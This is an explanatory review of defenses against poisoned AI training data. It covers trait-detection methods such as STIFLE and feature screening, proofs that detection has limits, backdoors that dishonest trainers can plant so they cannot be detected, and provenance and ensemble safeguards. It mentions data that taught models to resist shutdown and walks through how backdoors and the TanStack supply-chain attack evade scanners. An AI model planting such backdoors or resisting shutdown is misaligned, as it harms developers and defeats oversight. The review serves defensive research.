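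Ranking individual tokens worked better than ranking whole examples, which fits Schrodi and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on a few positions in the text. EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three attribution methods, but it usually did worse than locating those positions by comparing teachers with different preferences. The attribution methods require sample answers that name the animal instead of such teachers, but with either approach the defender must already know or guess the preference.

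### Finding an unknown trait

In October 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* introduced STIFLE, a method that can identify a subliminal trait without such a guess. It needs several datasets for different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The defender trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Learning to write code and learning to summarize news should change the weights in different ways, but the teacher's trait should change them in much the same way each time.

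The method looks for the change that the training runs share most consistently:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S describes how the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the changes vary a lot. Suppose the trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three runs, while a skill contributes 1, 5 and 9. The skill's average is five times the trait's, but if the two vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, which gives about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill.

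Tests of STIFLE used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task evaluated, the trait's direction in the weight changes was estimated from the other nine. Removing that direction could eliminate the preference while preserving the model's performance on the task. Strongly exaggerating it made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A defender could therefore discover the trait by reading those answers, without knowing in advance to ask about animals.

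This works much better than attribution for an unknown trait, but it requires several datasets from the same teacher, and a single file from a hub does not come with others. A developer could perhaps divide a large file by task, but the study did not test this. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently in every dataset, and the researchers left backdoors for future work. It identifies a change in the model but not the examples that caused it. It always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, and a person still has to judge whether the exaggerated behavior is harmful.

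### Predicting the effect before training

An approach that takes less compute is to use an existing model to predict what the data would teach. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) does this for preference pairs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The method groups related features and looks for groups that are more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. If flattery is more common in the preferred answers, for example, training will probably make the model flatter its users more.

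The researchers predicted how training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, would change a model's answers, then tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect) for changes across the dataset and 0.58 for changes that depended on the kind of prompt. Using the method, they also found that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on a safety test after training than before.

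This screening does not require the developer to name the bad behavior in advance, but a person has to inspect the results and decide which changes are unwanted. It also needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, which ordinary instruction data lacks. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, and some were too small to change the model noticeably, so training could not confirm the predictions for them. Because the method relies on recognizable concepts, it may miss a preference that spreads through lists of numbers.

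Other screens look only for concepts chosen beforehand. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured whether training data activated eight personality traits inside a model, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers point out that this method cannot flag data whose harmful effect nobody has anticipated, which they consider the most important case when screening real-world data.

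*From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines a more general task: predicting unintended behavior from a whole dataset and the model that will train on it. It argues that checking a model after training takes substantial resources and may come too late. In its tests, neither people nor leading language models could effectively identify the hidden signals by reading the data. Even a correct prediction would apply only to the dataset as a whole, since the paper leaves identifying individual bad examples to later work.

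Language models did better at this kind of prediction in the study by Ye and colleagues. Participants read examples from a dataset and chose which of eight behaviors it would cause. Because most datasets caused more than one, a random guess was right 50% of the time. The 21 machine learning researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 picked the behavior that the search had aimed for only 57% of the time. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

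A hub would not have a list of eight possible answers. In another test, an LLM auditor made four guesses about each dataset without a list. For 19% of the datasets, all four guesses missed the intended behavior. But every dataset had a side effect, so the study does not measure how often the auditor would predict one for harmless data.

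## Can poisoned data be detected even in principle?

All the methods described so far miss some kinds of poison. Better methods may catch more, but there are mathematical limits on what any method can do. Some of the best-known limits also apply to malicious code, which people scan for successfully every day, so those limits can't explain why data is harder to check.

### Perfect malware detection is also impossible

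Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can detect every computer virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects another program only if the detector does not flag it as a virus. The detector would be wrong either way.

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The most famous example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans uses it for a second proof that perfect virus detection is impossible. He starts with any program, prevents it from changing files, and adds a final instruction to infect another program. The result behaves as a virus only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector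 would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, such as whether a package steals passwords, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Scanning can still be useful despite these limits. Evans points out that a detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but can still be right about nearly all the programs it is run on. Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, although none can detect every possible virus. PyPI's administrators did not need a perfect scanner, since they were willing to miss some malware if the false alarms stopped.

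Undecidability is arguably less of a problem for training data, because a training run with a fixed number of steps always ends, while a program may run forever. A developer who wants to know whether a dataset makes a particular model name the United Kingdom in reply to a particular question can train the model and ask it. This may be expensive, but it creates no logical contradiction. It is harder to choose the question and to decide whether the answer is evidence of an attack.

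### A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the data, like whiskers in pictures of cats. To demonstrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and left the labels unchanged. The model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added to them.

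The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labeled. An unpoisoned collection could also contain many cats in hats, if its contributors liked dressing up their pets. A detector that flagged the attacker's pictures would then have to flag the contributors' pictures too.

Some features act as triggers even when no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Text probably contains such features too. In a company's customer service records, for example, nearly every message containing the word "refund" might receive the same paragraph about returns. A model trained on those records could learn to produce that paragraph whenever it sees the word, just as it would learn a backdoor.

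Many filters treat poisoned examples as outliers, an approach from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. Its guarantees rely on knowing something about the honest data. If the data roughly follows a bell curve, for example, a measurement far from the center is suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs or prose are distributed. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, detecting backdoors is "fundamentally ill-defined".

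They sort the assumptions behind existing defenses into four groups, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model represents poisoned and clean examples differently | An attacker who knows about the defense can make the representations similar |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker can use a different form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Clean-label examples can improve it |
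| A model can perform well using only features that many examples share | Rare examples often matter for good performance |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures depend on the first assumption. ONION depends on a version of the second, that the trigger is improbable text. Under the fourth assumption, a developer can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed, but in practice the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples unless the developer accepts a large loss of accuracy.

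### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one that is tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which each additional training example changes the model most. For a feature φ, they define

g(k) = average model output on examples with φ, after training on k other examples with φ

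s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here measures how strongly the model favors the label in the dataset, and s(k) is the feature's strength. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps a model recognize the breed much better, while one more picture containing grass changes very little.

A backdoor has no effect before the model is trained on poisoned examples and a large effect afterward, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker backdoor first.

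Measuring the strength of every possible feature directly would be infeasible, so the researchers trained many models on random parts of the dataset and recorded how each model responded to each example. They used these results to estimate how much including one example in training changes a model's output on another, treating these effects as additive. They then looked for the group of examples whose members most strengthen one another's effect.

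Their guarantee applies if the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in the same number of examples by at least δ, where

δ > 2pC × √ε × n^(1/4)

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the size of the dataset, ε is the error from treating the effects as additive, and C is a constant. If this condition holds, the highest-scoring group consists of exactly the poisoned examples.

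Finding that group is hard. The defender does not know p, and even with p known, the search is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver needed several days for a simplified version of one case, so the researchers used a faster approximate search, which the guarantee does not cover.

The filter was tested on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 small models trained for each. Before filtering, models correctly labeled between 11% and 76% of pictures with the trigger, depending on the attack. After filtering and retraining, they labeled 83% to 85% correctly, but their accuracy on normal pictures fell by one to four percentage points. Activation clustering barely helped in several of the same tests. A competing filter did slightly better against six of the eight attacks, but against one of the other two, accuracy on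 pictures with the trigger was 71%.

The assumption failed at first in one test. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, even a random half of the dataset contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully, so more poisoned pictures made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% samples instead. They found the cause by examining the strength of a trigger they had planted themselves, which a real defender could not do.

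The filter also removes examples even when none are poisoned. It ranked all the pictures and discarded the top 10% in most tests, although as few as 1.5% of the pictures were poisoned. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature might be a tennis ball or the word "refund", and the filter would remove examples containing it. Training 100,000 copies of a language model would also be far too expensive.

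### When two authors could produce the same file

The most basic limit on detection applies to every filter. Suppose a tourist board runs a chatbot instructed to love the United Kingdom. An employee collects the chatbot's short answers to general questions, removes any that mention the country so that developers elsewhere can use the rest, and publishes the dataset. An attacker uses the same model, instructions and filter to make a poisoned dataset. The employee and the attacker are equally likely to produce any given file.

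A test that sees only the file must treat both authors alike. Bayes' rule shows what the file can contribute:

odds of an attack after reading = odds before reading × P(file | attacker) / P(file | honest author)

The two probabilities are equal in this example, so reading the file leaves the odds unchanged. If one in 1,000 uploads of this kind came from an attacker, the chance that this one did would still be one in 1,000, however carefully someone inspected it. For most malicious packages, the ratio between the two probabilities is very large, because honest programmers almost never write code that steals private keys.

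Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson proved a formal version of this argument in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (June 2026), which is about machine control, not language. In their setting, an operator does not know exactly how a machine works, so they record its inputs and sensor readings and use the records to design a controller. The operator stores some of the records securely, but an attacker can change the others.

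In a simple example, a machine has two sensors, and an attacker can alter only the first sensor's records. At some moment the first sensor reads 5 and the second reads 3. The operator might instead own a machine whose first sensor also responds to whatever the second measures, and so would read 8. If the attacker subtracts the second reading from the first at every moment, the stored values are again 5 and 3. The second machine's altered records are then identical to the first machine's honest records, so any detector that approves one set must approve the other.

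Shinohara and colleagues show that such pairs exist whenever at least one sensor's records are unprotected. Knowing the maximum number of altered sensors does not help. They also prove that an operator who wants a worst-case guarantee can do no better than to ignore the unprotected records.

This result assumes a linear system and an attacker who knows everything about the machine, so it does not prove that every poisoned text dataset could have come from an honest author. But in any setting, if an honest author and an attacker could have produced the same file, examining the file cannot show which of them did.

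The proof also suggests that information from outside the suspect records could help reveal an attack. An operator who knows how the sensors respond, or has a long stretch of records that nobody altered, can sometimes detect one. Shinohara and colleagues combine protected records with clean measurements from later operation to reconstruct most of the original data and work out what the attacker changed.

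### When poisoned examples look slightly different

Real attackers and honest authors will rarely produce data with exactly the same probabilities. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how large the difference must be for detection to be possible. The paper measures the difference by total variation (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example.

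Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and a detector knows the exact probabilities of both kinds of example. Its chance of error is at least

1/2 − (γN / 2) × TV

where N is the number of examples and γ is the share that are poisoned. If the TV is 0, the detector can only guess. In the imaginary file of 52,000 examples with 250 poisoned, γN is 250, so an error rate of 5% requires a TV of at least 0.0036. That is a small difference, and the formula does not prove that it would be enough, but it leaves room for detection when weak evidence adds up over many examples.

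Real defenders do not know what poison looks like. Pichler and colleagues therefore also considered a detector that knows exactly how clean data is distributed but must work against any attack. An invented case shows why this is much harder. Honest authors are equally likely to write any of a huge number of possible examples, while an attacker secretly chooses 1% of them at random and writes only those. The two sources differ greatly, with a TV of 0.99. But an honest author might have written any of the poisoned examples, and the detector does not know which 1% the attacker chose. The only clue is that the attacker will start to repeat examples sooner, because the attacker's pool is smaller.

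The researchers proved that a detector can reach an error rate of α against all such attacks only if

N ≥ ln(2α) / 2 + √( (ln 2α)² / 4 + (β|X| − 1) × ln(1 / 2α) )

Here |X| is the number of possible examples and the TV is at least 1 − β, where β is 1% in the invented case. If an example is 100 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible examples. An error rate of 5% would then require about 10^234 examples, far more than anyone could collect. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

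These are worst cases. Most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish that no honest author would write, and real attackers do not choose from them at random. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can succeed in specific situations, and conclude that a successful one must use some knowledge about the attacker, whether or not its designers say so. For example, a defender can quickly spot the pattern in the old bird names if they know which names went out of use after 1838. Otherwise, they may just see a list of unfamiliar birds.

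Almost all the defenses the researchers looked at had been tested only on backdoored models, so their false positive rates on clean models had not been measured.

### Could robust training avoid the problem?

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows that, in one setting, training a model to ignore triggers is not an easier alternative to detecting poison. The paper compares backdoor filtering, which means removing enough poison to make the remaining data safe to train on, with robust generalization, which means producing a model that classifies new inputs correctly even when they contain triggers. It proves that the two tasks are nearly equivalent statistically, so a method for either one can be turned into a method for the other.

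If a filter removes most of the harmful examples and keeps nearly all the clean ones, the developer can train a robust model on what is left. Conversely, if the developer already has a model that triggers do not fool, it will give a poisoned example the correct label where the dataset gives the wrong one. The developer can then remove the examples where the model and the dataset disagree.

The proofs depend on several conditions:

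- The task has two possible labels, and one correct rule determines the label of every clean example.
- The poisoned examples are mislabeled, and adding the trigger does not change an example's true label.
- The developer knows the full set of changes that an attacker might use as a trigger, though not which one the attacker chose.
- The dataset contains enough clean examples for the complexity of the task. This complexity, measured by a quantity called the VC dimension, must be finite.
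- At most a third of the data is poisoned when going from filtering to robust training, or a sixth when going the other way. For the second direction, the training method must also tolerate twice the actual share of poison.

The equivalence covers the amount of data needed. It extends to computing time only if the developer can efficiently find a model that makes the fewest mistakes under all the allowed changes, which may be intractable for some tasks. A related problem is calculating how much label tampering a dataset can withstand before the classification of one chosen input changes. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the exact answer is NP-complete, and so computationally hard, even for linear classifiers, which are very simple models that separate two classes with a straight boundary. They could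 still calculate upper and lower limits.

Manoj and Blum also showed that, under similar assumptions, a developer can either train a robust model or discover that the data is corrupted. The developer trains the model to give the right label under every allowed change to the input. With enough poison, no model can fit both the clean and the mislabeled examples, so the training error stays high. In a test on handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned examples.

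In Manoj and Blum's setting, an attack can succeed even when poison makes up a vanishingly small share of the data, as long as the number of poisoned examples is large enough. Souly and colleagues observed the same pattern in language models four years later. Manoj and Blum trace this vulnerability to a model's spare capacity, meaning its ability to learn the correct rule and also memorize arbitrary answers for inputs that never occur in normal data. The attack they describe is impossible without such capacity, but large language models presumably have plenty of it.

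The theorem does not cover most poison in instruction data. A request for a story has no single correct answer, nobody can list every phrase or subject that might serve as a trigger, and clean-label examples are not mislabeled. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that robust training is about as hard to achieve as filtering, not that a good filter exists.

### What poisoned labels can teach, a defender can learn

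A result from October 2026 is more encouraging. Cryptography allows one person to easily produce codes that nobody else can imitate, even after seeing many examples. If an attacker could build a trigger like this, a defender who found some triggered inputs still could not predict the next one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot build such a trigger through poisoned labels alone.

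The proof starts from the fact that a backdoor has to be learned. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the training data shows the rule at work. Inputs that satisfy it come with the attacker's answer, and other inputs come with normal answers. If the attack succeeds, the trained model reacts to new triggers that were not in the data, so it must have learned the rule from the examples. In symbols,

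h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

S is the set of labeled examples, Train is the training procedure, and B checks whether the resulting model gives the attacker's answer to input x. The function h therefore predicts whether x is a trigger. A defender with a similar set of labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a predictor about as accurate as the attacker's backdoor.

Choosing a harder rule doesn't help the attacker, because if no efficient procedure can learn the rule from examples, the model can't learn it in training either.

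Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Other experiments used published attacks with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. The attacker and the defender trained on the same number of examples, and the attacker's included 10,000 triggers. The table shows how accurately each side's model told new triggers from other inputs. Guessing would give 50%.

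| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number at one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models memorized most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new inputs, so the backdoor was useless outside the training data.

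The proof generously assumes that the defender has full access to the model, knows the training procedure, and has at least as many labeled examples of triggers and other inputs as the attacker used. These examples must also represent the inputs the attacker has in mind. Kaneko notes that having the model's weights does not by itself provide these examples, and that working out a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

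Sometimes the defender can obtain examples from the backdoored model itself. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when an input contained all of a set of chosen strings. The defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to generate possible triggers, then labeled each one by checking whether the model gave the attacker's answer. This required the defender to know which answer to look for. The method worked well for sets of up to eight strings, though sets of three or more required a larger sample. Some attempts failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

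A scanner at a dataset hub has no such observations. The poisoned file contains the attacker's examples, and a defender who could recognize the attacker's answers could use them to learn the trigger, but recognizing them would already mean having found the poison. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning labeled datasets, deals with this by assuming that someone has independently verified a few examples as clean or poisoned, then using them to search the rest of the dataset. The verified examples are outside information, much like the protected records in the machine-control problem.

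The proof covers dirty-label poison because all the information about the trigger rule reaches the model through the answers. It also extends to poisoned preference pairs like Rando and Tramèr's, which an attacker can compute from labeled examples of the trigger. It doesn't cover clean-label attacks in which the attacker adjusts the inputs to suit the rule, since the inputs then also carry information about it. It also doesn't apply to the plain preferences in Phantom Transfer, which have no trigger rule to learn.

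### Undetectable backdoors from a dishonest trainer

Researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but those proofs concern an attacker who trains the model, not one who only poisons its data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by making tiny changes to the application.

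"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a construction in which the company training a model plants a backdoor without touching the training data. The company follows the agreed procedure, except that it replaces some of the random numbers used to set up the model with specially chosen ones that look random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights stays fixed after the random setup.

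*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks. For any input, the backdoor lets the trainer find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. The distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. The result requires a first layer that is random, stays fixed during training and compresses its input heavily. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Again, the training data is identical to that of an honest model.

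These attackers control the training process, while someone who uploads a dataset to a hub does not choose the random numbers that other people use in training. The data isn't poisoned in either case, so a scan of it would find nothing. The results are a reason to be careful with models from untrusted trainers, but they do not show that poisoned datasets are undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not be this well hidden, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of it. This is a conjecture, and spectral signatures have since missed several kinds of poison.

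### Poison by intent, content or effect

Whether a dataset can be checked for poison also depends on what "poison" means. One definition is based on intent and covers data that someone made or altered to change a model's behavior for their own purposes. Another is based on content and covers data that contains something forbidden, such as wrong answers or instructions for a crime. A third is based on effect and covers data that makes a model behave badly when trained on it, whatever the author wanted.

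For most malware, these definitions agree. They come apart for the attacker's United Kingdom dataset and the tourist board's identical one.

| Definition | Evidence needed | Altered LiteLLM package | Attacker's dataset | Tourist board's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Who made the file, and why | Malicious | Poisoned | Not poisoned |
| Content | The file itself | Malicious | Not poisoned | Not poisoned |
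| Effect | What happens after running or training | Malicious | Poisoned | Poisoned |

The last row assumes that a preference for the United Kingdom counts as bad behavior. Such judgments can be hard to make about software too. Evans's example is a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, a welcome ad blocker or a trade-off the user has accepted. Cohen's definition of a virus includes even a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) if it compiles a new version of itself. But an analyst can at least describe exactly what these programs do.

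Intent matters most when deciding whom to blame or ban, but the text of a file may contain no evidence of it. Defining poison by intent also excludes accidents, such as the business skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which a developer would want to know about just as much as an attack.

Content is the easiest to inspect, and a hub could ban particular kinds of text. Such a ban would catch crude dirty-label poison but let both United Kingdom datasets through.

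Defining poison by its effect comes closest to what a developer cares about, but the effect does not depend on the file alone, as the Reagan dataset and the German number sequences showed. Under this definition, the same file can be poisoned for one developer and harmless for another, so a verdict has no clear meaning unless it specifies the model, the rest of the training data and the behavior tested.

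## If the content cannot be cleared, what can be checked instead?

Package registries also have defenses that don't depend on recognizing malicious content. A developer can check whether a file is the expected one, who published it, and how they produced it. The registry can hold back or remove a file. These defenses work on any kind of file, including a table of questions and answers.

### Fixed versions and file hashes

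A developer who always installs the newest version of a package accepts whatever its publisher uploaded last. The developer can instead fix the version and record the file's hash, so that the installer rejects any altered file.

The same check prevents a cheap attack on training data. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, explains that an attacker can buy expired addresses and replace the pictures. Buying enough for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one collection as little as $60. The guidance therefore recommends that curators publish a hash of every item and that developers discard anything that doesn't match.

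A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its text twice a month at predictable times. An attacker can edit pages just before the copying starts, so the copy captures the edits before volunteers undo them. The guidance cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The hash would still match for everyone who later downloaded that copy. Likewise, every download of Draganov and colleagues' United Kingdom dataset can match the published file and still be poisoned.

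Pinning a version can prolong the harm, because a developer who pinned a poisoned version will keep using it after the owner publishes a clean one.

### Signatures and publishers

A digital signature connects a file to a publisher, who creates the signature with a secret key. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The NSA guidance calls for signatures on all data that affects a model's weights, including human feedback, and for whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision. Verification would fail if someone flipped a preference label after the publisher signed the file, but it would not detect a label the publisher flipped before signing.

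A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved this version of the dataset, but not that this person was honest, had checked the data, or was the key's rightful owner. Even an honest publisher may have copied poisoned rows from someone else.

Buying or downloading only from reputable publishers excludes anonymous uploaders, who can attack at little risk. But reputable publishers can lose control of their accounts. On June 1, 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages, according to Unit 42, a security research group. The attacker bypassed code review, and the packages came from Red Hat's own publishing system.

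### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Provenance is a record of who made a file, what they made it from, and how. On npm, a signed provenance record identifies the source repository and the automated process that built a package, so a user can reject an imitation built elsewhere. In 2026, however, attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid provenance records.

The best-documented case is the attack of May 11 on TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, describes it in three steps:

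1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated process ran the proposed code with access that outsiders should not have had.
2. This code placed altered files in a cache, a shared store that TanStack's release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, the altered files took a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

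The provenance records correctly identified TanStack's repository and release process, and nothing distinguished them from the records of legitimate packages. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2 of its standard, not Level 3 as some reports said. Unlike Level 2, Level 3 requires the build system to keep one build from interfering with another, which would have blocked this attack. But even Level 3 only guarantees that the system faithfully turned the source code into a package, not that the code was written with good intentions.

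A similar attack followed in August. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one npm package, all with valid provenance. JFrog's *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* also reports that the provenance was real, but notes that provenance shows only where the publishing job ran. Both companies sell security products. OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that the ten versions were malicious but doesn't mention provenance, so the evidence that the malicious packages had valid provenance is stronger for TanStack.

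People could still find the malware by examining these packages. The OSV entry describes a 5.4-megabyte scrambled program in a package that had no legitimate use for it. The United Kingdom dataset contains nothing as easy to see.

### What a provenance record for data would need

A record like npm's could accurately show which account built the United Kingdom dataset and with which script, but a developer would learn more from how its answers were produced.

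| Information recorded | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what wrote each answer | Many answers from one unknown contributor or an unusual model | Whether the writer was biased |
| The prompts and any hidden instructions | An instruction to love the United Kingdom | A preference trained into the model's weights |
| Who or what chose each label | One rater behind most labels about a company | Whether that rater was honest |
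| The filters, and what they removed | A filter that deletes every mention of one country | Whether the filter had an innocent purpose |

The removed examples matter because an attacker can bias a dataset just by choosing which examples to keep. In Magistrali and colleagues' dataset, a neutral model wrote the number sequences and a biased judge selected among them. A record that covered only the surviving sequences and the model that wrote them would have missed the judge's influence.

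An attacker would also lie about all of this, so someone else has to record it as the work happens. A company that runs a language model for customers could sign a statement of which model it ran, the instructions the model received and the answers the model produced. This would be harder for text written by people, because a signature can show who submitted an answer but not whether that person wrote it or copied it from a chatbot.

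SLSA suggests a further check for software, in which independent parties rebuild a package from the same source and compare the results. Someone could try this with machine-written data by using the same model, prompts and random settings. A match would support the record of how the data was made, but it would not rule out poison, because a teacher model biased toward the United Kingdom would produce the same poisoned answers again.

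With a reliable record of who published each dataset, a developer could tell the attacker from the tourist board even though their datasets are identical. A developer who wanted a model without the preference would still have to reject both files.

### Testing the model that wrote the data

If a model wrote the data, a developer can question that model instead of searching the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* proposes this, together with tracking provenance, as an approach that "may still be effective" where inspecting content fails, but does not test it.

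Its main advantage is that it requires no training. Asking one of that study's teacher models for its favorite animal would probably have revealed the preference immediately.

But the preference came from a hidden instruction, and the tester would have to use the same instruction to detect it. Without it, the model would have given its usual answers, so someone who knew only the model's name would have found nothing wrong.

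The tester also has to ask about the right trait. Questioning a teacher with a backdoor has the same limits as questioning any other backdoored model. A clean result doesn't clear the dataset, because someone may have selected or edited the teacher's answers afterward. Some poison, such as the old bird names, has no teacher.

### Quarantine and removal

A short delay before using new releases, like Dependabot's, can help a lot. In the TanStack attack, a user who waited a day would have avoided the malicious versions. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside researcher detected them within 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked them as unsafe within an hour, and npm removed the files that evening.

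Quarantining a dataset is unlikely to help as much as quarantining a package, since no dataset hub is publicly known to check text for poison. Waiting could still help if other developers train on the data and notice a strange result, or if someone discovers that an attacker had taken over the publisher's account. But a month without reported problems is much weaker evidence of safety for a dataset than for a popular package.

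Removing a file prevents new downloads but may not repair the damage. The OSV entry warns that deleting the malicious npm package may leave other malicious software behind, because an attacker may have taken control of the computer. The owner can at least erase the computer and reinstall its software, but a developer who has trained on poisoned data has to retrain the model, preferably from a copy saved before the poison entered. Even if provenance records didn't prevent the poisoning, the developer can use them to identify which models and later datasets used the file.

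### What official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance, published in May 2025, recommends that organizations keep a signed, append-only record of data changes, check it before each training run, and stop if the check fails. It also recommends that curators certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material at publication. Developers are advised to consider demanding a certificate that the data contains no *known* compromised material, which is a much weaker assurance.

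The guidance describes filtering as "a best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. It calls for providers to disclose their filtering methods and evidence that those methods work. It also warns that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model.

Its advice to outnumber a small amount of poison with clean data now looks doubtful. Adding clean data made little difference to the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and it created a backdoor in those of Clarke and colleagues.

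In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued further guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It says that prevention is often more effective than detection for data. It advises organizations to use reputable sources, keep outside data on isolated systems, and scan it for malicious content and poison before moving it, but doesn't explain how to scan for poison. It also notes that hashes and signatures don't detect changes made before publication, and that methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation are still under development.

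The same guidance states that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organizations have been victims, but it does not name them. Both documents also recommend ensembles, groups of separately trained models, because poison may affect only some of the models.

### Letting 101 models vote

An ensemble can come with a mathematical guarantee that limits the effect of poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and gives the answer that most models choose. A fixed rule assigns every example to one part, so adding a poisoned example changes only one model's training data and therefore at most one vote.

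Suppose 101 models decide whether a review is favorable, and 70 say yes while 31 say no. Each vote that switches from yes to no reduces the lead by two. After 19 switches, the result is still yes, by 51 to 50. Poison confined to 19 of the parts therefore cannot change the answer, whatever it says and whether or not anyone finds it. A twentieth switch could reverse the result. In general, the number of switches that the result can withstand is

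(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2

rounded down.

The guarantee is weak against larger amounts of poison. If the imaginary file of 52,000 examples were split at random into 101 parts, the 250 poisoned examples would reach about 93 of them. Each part would have about 515 examples, with two or three poisoned on average. That may be too few to plant a backdoor in any of the models, but the guarantee has to hold even if one is enough. To guarantee a result against all 250, the developer would need at least 501 models, all agreeing, each trained on only about 104 examples.

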